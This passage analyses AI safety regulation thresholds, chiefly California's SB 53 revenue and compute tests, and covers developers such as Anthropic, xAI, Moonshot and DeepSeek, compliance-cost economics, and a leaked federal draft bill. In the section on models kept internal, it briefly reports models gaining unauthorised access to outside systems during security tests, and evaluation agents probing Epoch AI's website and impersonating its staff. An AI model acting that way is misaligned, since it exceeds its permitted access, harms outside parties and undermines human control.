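Safe Superintelligence is the closest example of the kind of company that critics of revenue tests have in mind. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it had no revenue and was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation of over $30 billion. The round came to $2 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*, which adds that the company aims to build models well beyond those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

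That is enough money for a frontier model. At the H100 price used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so $2 billion would pay for 14 runs. The company could afford fewer in practice, because research and failed attempts also cost money. If the final run is only a tenth of a model's total cost, as Appenzeller and Perault think it can be, the model would cost about $1.4 billion and the company could afford only one.

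Nobody outside Safe Superintelligence knows whether it has trained a model on that scale. If it has, it will stay in California's lower tier as long as it has no large sales or high-revenue affiliate, however capable the model is. Europe's rules might not fill the gap, because they generally apply only once a provider puts a model on the market.

In *How Can Investors Continue Funding AI Developers?*, Palazzolo described a "flood of new model makers with no product, let alone revenue" in early 2025, and named Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, as another example. Thinking Machines released a model called Inkling in July 2026, but the model's training compute and the company's revenue are both unknown.

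### Revenue from other businesses

xAI, the developer of Grok, shows the affiliate rule at work. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, far above California's line. xAI's own revenue for 2025 is unknown, but the rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and Elon Musk had forecast that SpaceX would take in about $15.5 billion in 2025. Together they are about thirty times above the revenue threshold. Grok 3 came out a year before the purchase, when xAI was a separate company. A regulator applying the test then would have had to decide whether Musk controlled both companies.

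xAI may no longer need the help. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, describes a reported contract under which Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. At that rate, a single customer brings in $500 million in about 12 days. The law counts this rent in the same way as sales of Grok, although it says nothing about how capable Grok is or how many people use it.

Large incumbents easily exceed the revenue threshold. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, 700 times the threshold, so only the compute test could keep Google out of the upper tier. Epoch AI's highest numerical estimate of training compute for a Google model was 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but it had no estimates for Google's newer and probably larger models.

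### Moonshot and DeepSeek

Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, may be the clearest example of a developer that a revenue test would miss. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the company's financial adviser put its annual recurring revenue at more than $200 million, less than half of California's revenue threshold. Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the model came close to the best American models on early tests, but cautioned that such tests can overstate how well a model does real work.

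The compute test would exempt Moonshot anyway. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on K3's predecessor, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. Moonshot AI lists 104 billion active parameters for K3. If the company used as many tokens as before, the total is:

6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24

If Moonshot pretrained K3 on as many tokens as K2, it used about 3 percent less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, before any post-training. K3 would reach that threshold with about 16 trillion tokens, so it has probably crossed it. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would take about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2 used, which is unlikely. Abolishing California's revenue test would therefore probably give Moonshot no new duties.

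DeepSeek is in much the same position as Moonshot. The estimate of 9.4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a minimum, but the true figure would have to be about ten times higher to reach California's compute threshold. DeepSeek's revenue is unknown. For both companies, a backer's revenue would also count if it controlled the developer. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba and Tencent, and DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund started by the same founder.

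### Eight developers against the three lines

The table adds the French company Mistral, whose Mistral Large 2 is above the EU's threshold by Epoch AI's estimate.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Training compute of a leading model | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Above $500 million? | Sources and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $350 billion | Gemini 1.0 Ultra: 5.0 × 10^25; newer models unknown | Yes | Unknown, probably yes | Yes | Alphabet's results for 2024; Epoch AI, mid-2025 |
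| Anthropic | $4.59 billion | Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably | Yes, since January 2026 | Almazora, October 2026; Epoch AI, mid-2025 |
| xAI, within SpaceX | xAI alone unknown; SpaceX $15.5 billion | Grok 3: 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through SpaceX | Musk's forecast, June 2025; Epoch AI, mid-2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | None in early 2025; since then unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not | Fortune, February 2025 |
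| Thinking Machines | None in early 2025; since then unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Palazzolo, early 2025 |
| Moonshot | Over $200 million, recurring | Kimi K3: about 9.7 × 10^24 with K2's token count | Probably | Probably not | Probably not | Fortune and Moonshot AI, July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: at least 9.4 × 10^24 | Borderline | No | Unknown | DeepSeek's figures, April 2026 |
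| Mistral | Unknown | Mistral Large 2: 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Epoch AI, mid-2025 |

Google, Anthropic and xAI are the only developers that clearly or probably meet both California's compute test and its revenue test. The revenue test could exempt Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines. Moonshot and DeepSeek use too little compute to be covered, regardless of their revenue.

### Models that a company keeps to itself

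A laboratory can put other people at risk with a model it never sells. Almazora quotes a warning in Anthropic's S-1 that using AI to speed up the company's own research may make its models advance faster than its safety measures. Testing can also lead to incidents that don't depend on a sale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, notes that the filing discloses cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a similar incident from October 2026, when AI agents in an evaluation involving another organisation, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff but reached no private data.

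SB 53's definitions include this danger. In the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, catastrophic risk includes risk from developing, storing or using a frontier model, as well as from deploying it. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company could therefore let contractors and outside testers use a model for months without deploying it in this sense.

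A frontier developer must publish its basic report only when it deploys a model, so a company that uses its model only internally doesn't have to publish one. Large frontier developers must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, but that duty depends on revenue. A laboratory that sells nothing usually has little revenue, so it is usually exempt from the only reporting duty written for unreleased models.

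A revenue test most directly misses frontier developers that have no product. They are also the hardest group to measure, since they have little reason to disclose how much compute they have used.

### Free downloads

Publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities without bringing the developer much money, because other firms can run the model and keep what their customers pay. Moonshot's revenue, for example, reflects little of other companies' use of its Kimi models. American hosting companies such as Fireworks offer Kimi K3, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private firms. Thinking Machines also used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling, according to Fortune.

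Low prices widen the difference. The table uses the prices Fortune reports per million output tokens and excludes other income, such as subscriptions.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens needed to earn $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable | $50 | 10 trillion |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | $15 | 33 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | 575 trillion |

DeepSeek would have to produce more than 57 times as much text as Anthropic to reach the revenue threshold. The developer of a cheap model can therefore stay below the threshold while the developer of an expensive model with the same abilities and use exceeds it.

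A developer that releases a model's weights cannot take them back. If its revenue passes $500 million the year after the release, the state can require a safety framework for its frontier models, but people who have already downloaded the weights can still remove the model's safeguards.

In late 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months overall. The gap in cybersecurity was larger, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

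Both figures understate the gap to the most capable models, because the leading laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. Even so, about half a year after a company in California's upper tier releases a model under safeguards, one with a comparable ability to find and exploit software flaws may be free to download. The revenue test can take longer than that to cover a fast-growing startup, which can stay below the threshold for more than a year after its sales take off. By then, anyone may be able to download a model as capable as the one that made the startup successful.

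### What keeps the gap small

Very few companies with low revenue can afford to stay at the frontier. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times the 2024 figure. That implies about $2.4 billion for 2024, more than Safe Superintelligence's entire $2 billion round. A company can pay for one very large training run with investors' money, but it will struggle to keep up for several years without customers.

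The argument has a limit, because Anthropic spent $2.4 billion, about six times its 2024 revenue. Investors will fund spending far above a company's sales if they expect sales to follow. Once sales grow, the exemption ends fairly soon. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, so the test would have covered it from January 2026. The exemption lasts longest for laboratories that investors fund for years without expecting a product, and few laboratories are funded that way.

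Revenue also reflects some kinds of harm reasonably well. A company with high sales usually has many customers who depend on it, so a fault in its model can affect all of them at once. More than half of the Fortune 500 each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. More customers also mean more people who might misuse a model. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. Sacra puts total revenue for that period at $33.2 billion, so these customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, at least three times the threshold. Many of the violations may have been commercial and endangered nobody.

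The link is much weaker for the disasters that SB 53 addresses. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon. One capable user could be enough to cause such an incident, even if the model has only a thousand users.

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold still has the lower tier's duties, such as reporting serious incidents, although SB 53 sets no fine for neglecting them. A company like Mistral also has the EU's full duties if its model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The remaining gap is mainly in safety frameworks, published risk assessments and reports on internal use.

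### The size of the gap today

One way to separate the causes is to change California's rule and see which of the eight developers would enter the upper tier.

| Change to the rule | Developers that might enter the upper tier |
|---|---|
| Drop the revenue test and keep 10^26 | Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, if they have trained a model that large |
| Lower the compute threshold to 10^25 and keep the revenue test | Mistral and DeepSeek, if their revenue is high enough |
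| Lower the compute threshold to 10^25 and drop the revenue test | Mistral, probably Moonshot, and perhaps DeepSeek, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines |

With the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the revenue test probably exempts a handful of companies at most, and possibly none. The compute threshold accounts for more of what the law misses. Even without the revenue test, it would exclude Kimi K3, the model in the table that best fits the worry that a company with little revenue could build a dangerous model.

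Neither change would do much to improve enforcement abroad. SB 53 applies to any developer that does business in California, but its largest penalty is $1 million per violation, and the Attorney General would have trouble collecting even that from a company whose staff and assets are in China. The EU can order a model off its market, but copies of open weights would remain on computers around the world. If Moonshot passed both of California's thresholds next year, it might give the state a safety framework because it wanted American customers, but the state would have little means of forcing it to.

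The revenue test will matter more as training gets cheaper and companies with modest sales can afford to use 10^26 operations. This will happen sooner if California lowers its compute threshold. If the threshold were 10^25 operations, low revenue would be the main reason Moonshot stayed out of the upper tier.

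## When does it make sense to exempt small firms from a safety rule?

In economic terms, exempting a firm from a safety rule makes sense when complying would cost more than the harm it would prevent. The usual argument for exempting small firms is that some compliance costs are fixed, meaning they are about the same for a company of any size. In the earlier example, a $2 million yearly programme cost the larger company 0.4 percent of its revenue and the smaller one 20 percent. Other costs, such as monitoring customers for misuse, grow with the business. Adding 0.1 percent of revenue for those brings the totals to 0.5 and 20.1 percent, so the gap hardly changes. *Does Size Matter?*, Bradford's review of research on the costs of regulation, found that larger firms spend less on compliance relative to their size, particularly when the costs are fixed.

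### How much compliance costs

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what it costs a single developer to comply with SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's Code of Practice. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* notes that the Code gives no figure. The Code says only that managing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the AI Act then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

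| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €2.0 billion | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

A hundredfold increase in compute raises the compliance cost by only about 70 percent, so most of that cost is fixed. The shares in the last column are less reliable. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, counted the purchase of all the chips as investment in a single model, which makes compliance look cheap. Training a model costs much less than buying the chips. *SB 53 FAQs* puts a training run at California's compute threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars, and a compliance cost of €1.4 million is roughly 2 percent of that.

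American estimates vary more. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models file quarterly reports, which it estimated would take 5,000 hours a year in total across as many as 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or $34,000 at a lawyer's wage of $101 an hour. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* reports that three trade groups called the estimate far too low, and that the head of a cryptocurrency company guessed $570,000 to $815,500 per company. Both figures cover only reporting, and the guess is about 17 to 24 times the official one.

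The assumed $2 million a year is therefore somewhat above the published figures. It could still be too low for a developer that releases several models a year or must pay for Illinois's yearly audits.

### Comparing the cost with the harm

A burden of 20 percent of revenue is a real hardship for a firm's owners, but it does not settle whether the rule is worthwhile. Two million dollars' worth of engineers' time is the same loss to society whichever company employs them. An exemption is efficient when:

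reduction in the yearly chance of harm × size of the harm < yearly cost of complying

Revenue does not appear in this comparison. It matters only if it helps to predict how much harm a firm's compliance would prevent.

The table compares two invented cases in which compliance costs every firm $2 million a year. In the first, the harm is bad advice to customers, which grows in proportion to sales, and compliance prevents harm worth 0.4 percent of revenue. In the second, the harm is a single disaster that does $1 billion in damage, roughly SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. Compliance cuts the yearly chance of that disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which reduces expected damage by $5 million a year.

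| Firm's revenue | Bad advice: harm prevented | Gain or loss from complying | Disaster: harm prevented | Gain or loss from complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $40,000 | −$1.96 million | $5 million | +$3 million |
| $100 million | $400,000 | −$1.6 million | $5 million | +$3 million |
| $500 million | $2 million | 0 | $5 million | +$3 million |
| $2 billion | $8 million | +$6 million | $5 million | +$3 million |

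In the first case, a $500 million revenue threshold exempts exactly the firms whose compliance would waste money. In the second case, society loses $3 million a year for every firm the threshold exempts. If the smallest firm could not afford to comply, the government could pay the entire $2 million cost and society would still be better off.

The second result depends on how well the duties work. Against a $1 billion disaster, a $2 million programme pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance by at least 0.2 percentage points (1 in 500). If it does less, it makes sense to exempt everybody, including Google. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 1 in 50,000 would be enough. This comparison shows that low revenue is no reason to exempt a developer if the harm doesn't depend on revenue. It cannot show that small developers should carry the full duties, because nobody has measured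 how much a published safety framework lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

### Two economic models of exemptions

*The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) gave an early formal treatment of lighter rules for smaller firms. In its model, the regulator taxes firms for the harm they do to others, and collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. Firms differ in size because some have better access to a scarce resource, such as good managers. When compliance costs larger firms less relative to their size, tiered rules can be "Pareto-superior" to uniform ones, making somebody better off and nobody worse off, but only under certain circumstances.

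Brock and Evans also assume that the government knows each firm's type. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, drops that assumption. In his model, the regulator can see how much a firm produces but not how productive it could be, so a capable firm can appear to be a small one by producing less.

In Kaplow's model, a firm must comply only if its output exceeds a threshold. Complying adds a fixed cost and a cost per unit, and it reduces, but does not eliminate, the harm from each unit. The most productive firms exceed the threshold and comply. Less productive firms would otherwise produce somewhat more than the threshold, but hold their output exactly at it to stay exempt. The least productive firms would produce less than the threshold anyway.

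Economists usually treat the firms that hold back as a pure loss. Kaplow points out that their lower output also does less harm, because even regulated output harms somebody. When a firm cuts its output to escape the rule:

change in harm = (exempt output × harm per unregulated unit) − (former output × harm per regulated unit)

Suppose a complying firm makes 100 units that do $1 of harm each, and an unregulated unit does $3 of harm. If the exemption threshold is 40 units and the firm cuts its output to 40 to qualify, total harm rises from $100 to $120. If the threshold is 20 units and the firm cuts its output to 20, total harm falls to $60.

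Kaplow also finds that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher threshold. For a firm that is only just willing to shrink to qualify for the exemption, the compliance cost it saves equals the profit it gives up, so the net effect on society is the change in harm. A higher threshold also lets firms that were already limiting their output to stay exempt produce more, which adds both profit and harm. If unregulated output is harmful enough, the best threshold is zero, however expensive compliance is.

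A regulator that could tax each unit of output for exactly the harm it does would not need a threshold. Firms would adopt the safer method whenever it saved them more in tax than it cost. Kaplow notes that governments rarely have such taxes, and setting one for AI would require pricing the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

Kaplow's model fits a revenue threshold for AI less well than it fits a factory. A factory that shrinks makes fewer harmful units, but an AI developer can keep its revenue down by charging less or giving its model away, and just as many people, or more, may then use the model. Society would lose the benefit of the safety duties without any reduction in harm. Kaplow's model fits a compute threshold better, because a developer that trains with less compute to stay below the threshold normally ends up with a weaker model.

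Kaplow sets aside two common reasons for favouring small firms, competition policy and the difficulty of raising money. A promising company might close because nobody will lend it $2 million for compliance, even though its future products would be worth far more. This difficulty is a good reason to exempt many startups, but it applies less to a company that has already raised enough to train a model with 10^26 operations.

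### Do firms stay small to avoid rules?

The best-known evidence comes from France, where a firm with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records from 1995 to 2007, including those of about 200,000 manufacturing firms. Normally the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. France instead had unusually many firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50, with fewer firms at every larger size than the pattern below 50 would predict.

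Garicano and his co-authors calculated from the size of these gaps that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They estimated that the economy lost 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained. Very productive firms did not stay small, because growth was worth more to them than avoiding the rules. Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn't always beautiful* adds that some firms just below the threshold split themselves into smaller companies.

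Some of the bulge at 49 employees comes from firms under-reporting their workforce. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, which are harder to falsify than the headcount on a tax return, and the bulge disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their workforce jumped from about 50 percent to 70 percent at the threshold. The share with a works council also followed the reported headcount, rising from about 25 to 60 percent once that headcount passed 49.

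This finding weakens the claim that firms stop hiring at 49 employees. It has less effect on the estimate of a 2.3 percent tax, because that estimate rests mainly on the scarcity of larger firms and was similar when Garicano's team used payroll data. But the estimate also assumes that firms above the threshold obey the rules, and many evidently did not.

American securities law provides a second test. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to have an outside auditor vouch for their internal financial controls, but exempts those whose "public float", the market value of the shares held by outsiders, is below $75 million. *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) uses company filings from 1993 to 2015 to compare the number of companies just below the threshold with the number expected if floats followed a smooth curve.

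Dharmapala found no clustering before the rule. From 2003 to 2015, there were 151 more filings with floats between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 expected, an excess of about 13 percent. Nearly all of the excess came before 2010. Dharmapala reads this as a sign that the rule was not very burdensome, but he acknowledges that companies may instead have found it expensive to reduce their float.

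Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, reach a higher estimate by studying three float thresholds, at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. They calculate that the disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company 4.1 percent of its market value, and that smaller companies face higher costs relative to their size because much of the cost is fixed. Companies near a threshold mostly replaced shares with debt and did not change their operations. Earlier work by Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, summarised by Dharmapala, found that some companies also cut investment.

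The exemption also had a drawback. Kaplow cites a study by Holder, Karim and Robin that found poorer financial reporting at exempt companies than at moderately larger ones.

Neither case directly shows how AI companies would respond to a $500 million revenue threshold. The French and American studies had thousands of firms near each threshold, but only a handful of companies have trained a model above 10^26 operations, too few to detect clustering statistically. The French duties also acted mainly as a cost per worker that continued as the firm grew, whereas a safety framework is mostly a fixed cost that soon becomes small relative to a growing company's size.

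By a rough calculation, few AI companies would hold back sales to stay under a $500 million revenue threshold. If a company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue, a $2 million compliance cost equals the profit on $10 million of sales. Only a company whose revenue would otherwise fall between $500 million and $510 million gains by stopping at the threshold. A company whose revenue is multiplying every year is unlikely to land in such a narrow range. If compliance cost $10 million, the range would extend to $550 million.

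Misreporting is a more serious concern. Ewens and colleagues consider gross revenue much harder to manipulate than public float, which is partly why they did not study a $1 billion revenue limit in the same body of law. That is reassuring for listed companies, which have audited accounts. But a private AI developer need not publish its revenue, and in New York each company judges for itself whether it is large enough to register. The French experience suggests that regulators should check the figure against a second source, such as tax filings. Splitting a company in two to stay under the threshold is less of a risk, because the American laws include affiliates' revenue.

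### When a firm cannot pay for the damage

Even without a safety rule, the prospect of a lawsuit gives a company some reason to be careful. That incentive is weak if the company could never pay the damages. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because a court cannot collect more than the company has.

In the disaster example, spending $2 million on safety lowers the yearly chance of $1 billion in damage by half a percentage point. For a company that would have to pay in full, this saves $5 million a year in expected damages, so the spending pays for itself. A company with $50 million in assets can lose only that much, so its expected saving is 0.5 percent of $50 million, or $250,000, and it will skip the precaution. Liability makes the $2 million worthwhile only for companies with at least $400 million to lose.

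A rule that applies before any harm occurs can deter companies that couldn't pay for the harm they might cause. The regulator can fine a company for failing to test its model, and the fine can be small enough for the company to pay. This is a standard economic argument for regulating in advance instead of relying on lawsuits, and it is strongest for the companies with the least money. Kaplow finds it ironic that the law often exempts these companies. He adds that small firms have less reputation to lose, and that being unable to pay damages gives them an unfair cost advantage. He cites Ringleb and Wiggins, who found a large increase in the number of small companies in hazardous industries where firms faced liability.

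An exemption based on ability to pay therefore removes the duty to act before an accident from the companies that lawsuits deter least. This is a minor problem when a small firm could pay for the worst likely accident, but a severe one for the disasters that SB 53 addresses.

*Welfare Enhancing Regulation Exemptions* (Mungan, 2010) proposes selling exemptions instead of granting them by size. If the regulator set an appropriate price, a firm that could avoid harm without following the rule would buy an exemption. For a catastrophic risk, the price would have to reflect the chance of disaster, and a startup with little cash might be unable to afford it.

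Revenue is also a poor guide to which companies are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. A laboratory with no sales and $2 billion from investors has a lot to lose, at least until it spends the money. A company with $600 million in sales and larger debts may have almost nothing left for victims, yet California treats it as the one with more resources. In a large enough catastrophe, every company would be judgment-proof, because none could pay for the damage.

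## Does a revenue exemption answer the ladder-pulling charge?

A revenue exemption answers only part of the ladder-pulling charge. The charge is that safety rules cost small firms more, that growing firms run into a barrier at the threshold, and that incumbents write the rules to suit themselves. An exemption removes most of the extra cost to small firms and moves the barrier to a point where a growing company can better afford it, but it doesn't change who writes the rules. A draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026 is a good test of all three claims, because Anthropic, one of the companies it would regulate, had been promoting it in Congress.

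### The leaked draft

Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, that never mentions Anthropic and leaves some penalties and time limits blank. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented a framework the company had been advocating since June, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

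Under the draft, the US Commerce Department would oversee the most powerful models, outside evaluators would assess them every 180 days, and a federal court could suspend a dangerous one for an initial 45 days. Like California's law, the draft has two tiers. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^25 operations, including those for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also has a $500 million revenue test.

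That revenue figure matches California's, but the compute threshold is ten times lower. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* reports that a bipartisan draft from June used roughly California's figures for both. The lower compute threshold comes from Anthropic's framework. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the rules as applying only to models above 10^25 operations from companies that earn more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A startup below both company thresholds would have no duties.

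Under the leaked draft, such a startup legally becomes a frontier developer once it begins a large enough training run, but the heavy duties probably still depend on revenue. According to Rijo's summary, "the biggest AI labs" would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside experts to check their models. The duties of developers below the revenue threshold are less certain, but may resemble the basic reports and incident reports required of California's lower tier.

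### Sacks's objections

In his October post about the draft, quoted by 24/7 Wall St., David Sacks conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but he objected that the compute threshold would eventually reach most of Silicon Valley. Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier.

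Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks objected that 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 that leading models take. He argued that rules meant for advanced systems would therefore cover developers of less capable ones, and that companies with more resources could absorb the cost more easily.

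The hundredfold gap is plausible, since Epoch AI had already estimated Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025. But a model trained with far less compute than the leading models can have similar abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to them on early tests, though its training probably took somewhere near 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^27 would limit the law to Sacks's true frontier companies but leave out models with much the same abilities.

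EconoTimes' account of his November remarks doesn't mention the revenue test, which greatly affects how many companies have the heavy duties. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies that Anthropic's framework would cover. The San Francisco Public Press had named the same five for California's law, although the framework's compute threshold is ten times lower. For now, "most of Silicon Valley" can only describe the lower tier, or a future in which many more companies pass both tests.

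### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to criticism of the draft in a post. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices. Cimino addressed four criticisms, about state laws, the power to block models, the definition of catastrophic risk and the updating of the law, but none of them about the compute threshold.

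Amodei said in October 2025 that SB 53 exempts companies with low revenue and that Anthropic had proposed the idea. This is still the company's main answer to the ladder-pulling charge. The record supports his claim about the proposal, but "exempts" is too strong, because a frontier developer with low revenue still has the lower tier's duties.

Anthropic did not design the exemption to spare itself, since the $100 million threshold it suggested would have made the company subject to the obligations immediately. The later increase to $500 million could have helped Anthropic only if the law had applied in 2025.

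Investors in startups asked for a similar exemption. The leaked draft's revenue threshold is a hundred times higher than the Colorado threshold that Appenzeller and Perault criticised, writing for Andreessen Horowitz. By their reasoning, the draft's revenue test is sound, and any complaint about its effect on startups would have to be about the lower tier.

Most positions on thresholds match the interests of those who hold them. Venture investors favour a measure that exempts companies without sales. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition, which included large businesses, opposed using company size at all. Anthropic is a partial exception because it proposed a measure that puts the burden on companies like itself.

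### The cost to small firms

For the heavy duties, the exemption largely answers the claim that safety rules cost small firms more. Under a pure compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a startup with $20 million in revenue would have to spend 10 percent of that revenue on the $2 million compliance programme described earlier once it trained a model above the threshold. The draft would probably spare it most of that cost.

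Companies in the lower tier would still have some fixed costs, though the amount is disputed. Estimates for the 2024 federal reporting proposal range from $34,000 to $815,500 a year, which would be 0.17 percent to about 4 percent of the startup's revenue. Sacks would have a reasonable complaint if the higher figure were right, and legislators could address it by simplifying the lower tier's reports or limiting them to serious incidents.

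Startups that build on other companies' models raise a harder problem. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that in July Sacks named Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor as American firms that had further trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on their own data. The draft adds the compute used in fine-tuning to that of the original training run. If Kimi K3 took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, as estimated earlier, a startup would need to add only about 3 × 10^23 to exceed 10^25. At the H100 speed and price used earlier, that would cost around $420,000.

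The result then depends on whether a company that finishes another company's training has "trained" the model. If it has, a small team could become a frontier developer for less than half a million dollars, and Sacks's prediction about Silicon Valley would look much more realistic. California probably avoids this by counting only the company's own computing. Under the European Commission's one-third rule, the startup would have to add about 3.2 × 10^24 operations to K3 to meet the threshold, which would cost roughly $4.5 million. Either rule would protect these startups better than a higher revenue threshold, which would not change who falls in the lower tier.

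Sacks also made a complaint in the July interview that no exemption can resolve. He said treating Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft would discourage American developers from building on them, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". A startup that loses access to a free base model is worse off even if it never has to file a safety report.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the former czar prefers product liability to an approval regime. Liability spares a startup the paperwork, but it has no built-in exemption for small firms, and one lawsuit could ruin a startup. A revenue exemption therefore gives small firms more certainty than liability does.

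### A barrier at $500 million

Under a compute threshold alone, the safety obligations apply once a company trains a large model, often before it has sold anything. The revenue test delays them until revenue reaches $500 million, when the $2 million programme would cost 0.4 percent of revenue. Even if outside evaluations every 180 days raised the cost to $10 million, the company would spend 2 percent of its revenue on the programme, while the startup with $20 million in revenue would spend half.

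The change becomes more valuable as computation gets cheaper. At the H100 price and the 30 percent yearly fall used earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million now and $2.3 million after five years, which is little more than the cost of one year of compliance. A pure compute threshold at that level would then be a serious obstacle for small developers, so Sacks is right that a fixed threshold becomes more of a burden on them over time.

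The invented companies below show where the burden would fall under three rules. The last column assumes that the draft counts all of a company's revenue, as California does.

| Company | 10^25 operations, no revenue test | California's law | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: $20 million in revenue, model at 2 × 10^25 | Full duties | None | Lower tier |
| Challenger: $400 million, model at 2 × 10^26 | Full duties | Lower tier | Lower tier |
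| Software company: $3 billion, model at 2 × 10^25 | Full duties | None | Full duties |
| Leading laboratory: $30 billion, model at 10^27 | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The software company loses most if the draft replaces California's law, because it goes from no duties to all of them. It can afford a safety plan, but it may also be a serious competitor to Anthropic, and the exemption does not cover it. If the draft followed Anthropic's June framework and counted only AI-related revenue, a software company with $300 million in AI sales would stay out of the upper tier unless it spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

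Companies just above the threshold bear the largest burden relative to their size. A $2 million programme would cost a company with $600 million in revenue 0.33 percent of that revenue. The same programme would cost Anthropic about 0.006 percent of the roughly $33 billion it took in during the first nine months of 2026. By this measure the smaller company's burden is about 55 times heavier, but it is still small enough that few companies would hold back sales to avoid it.

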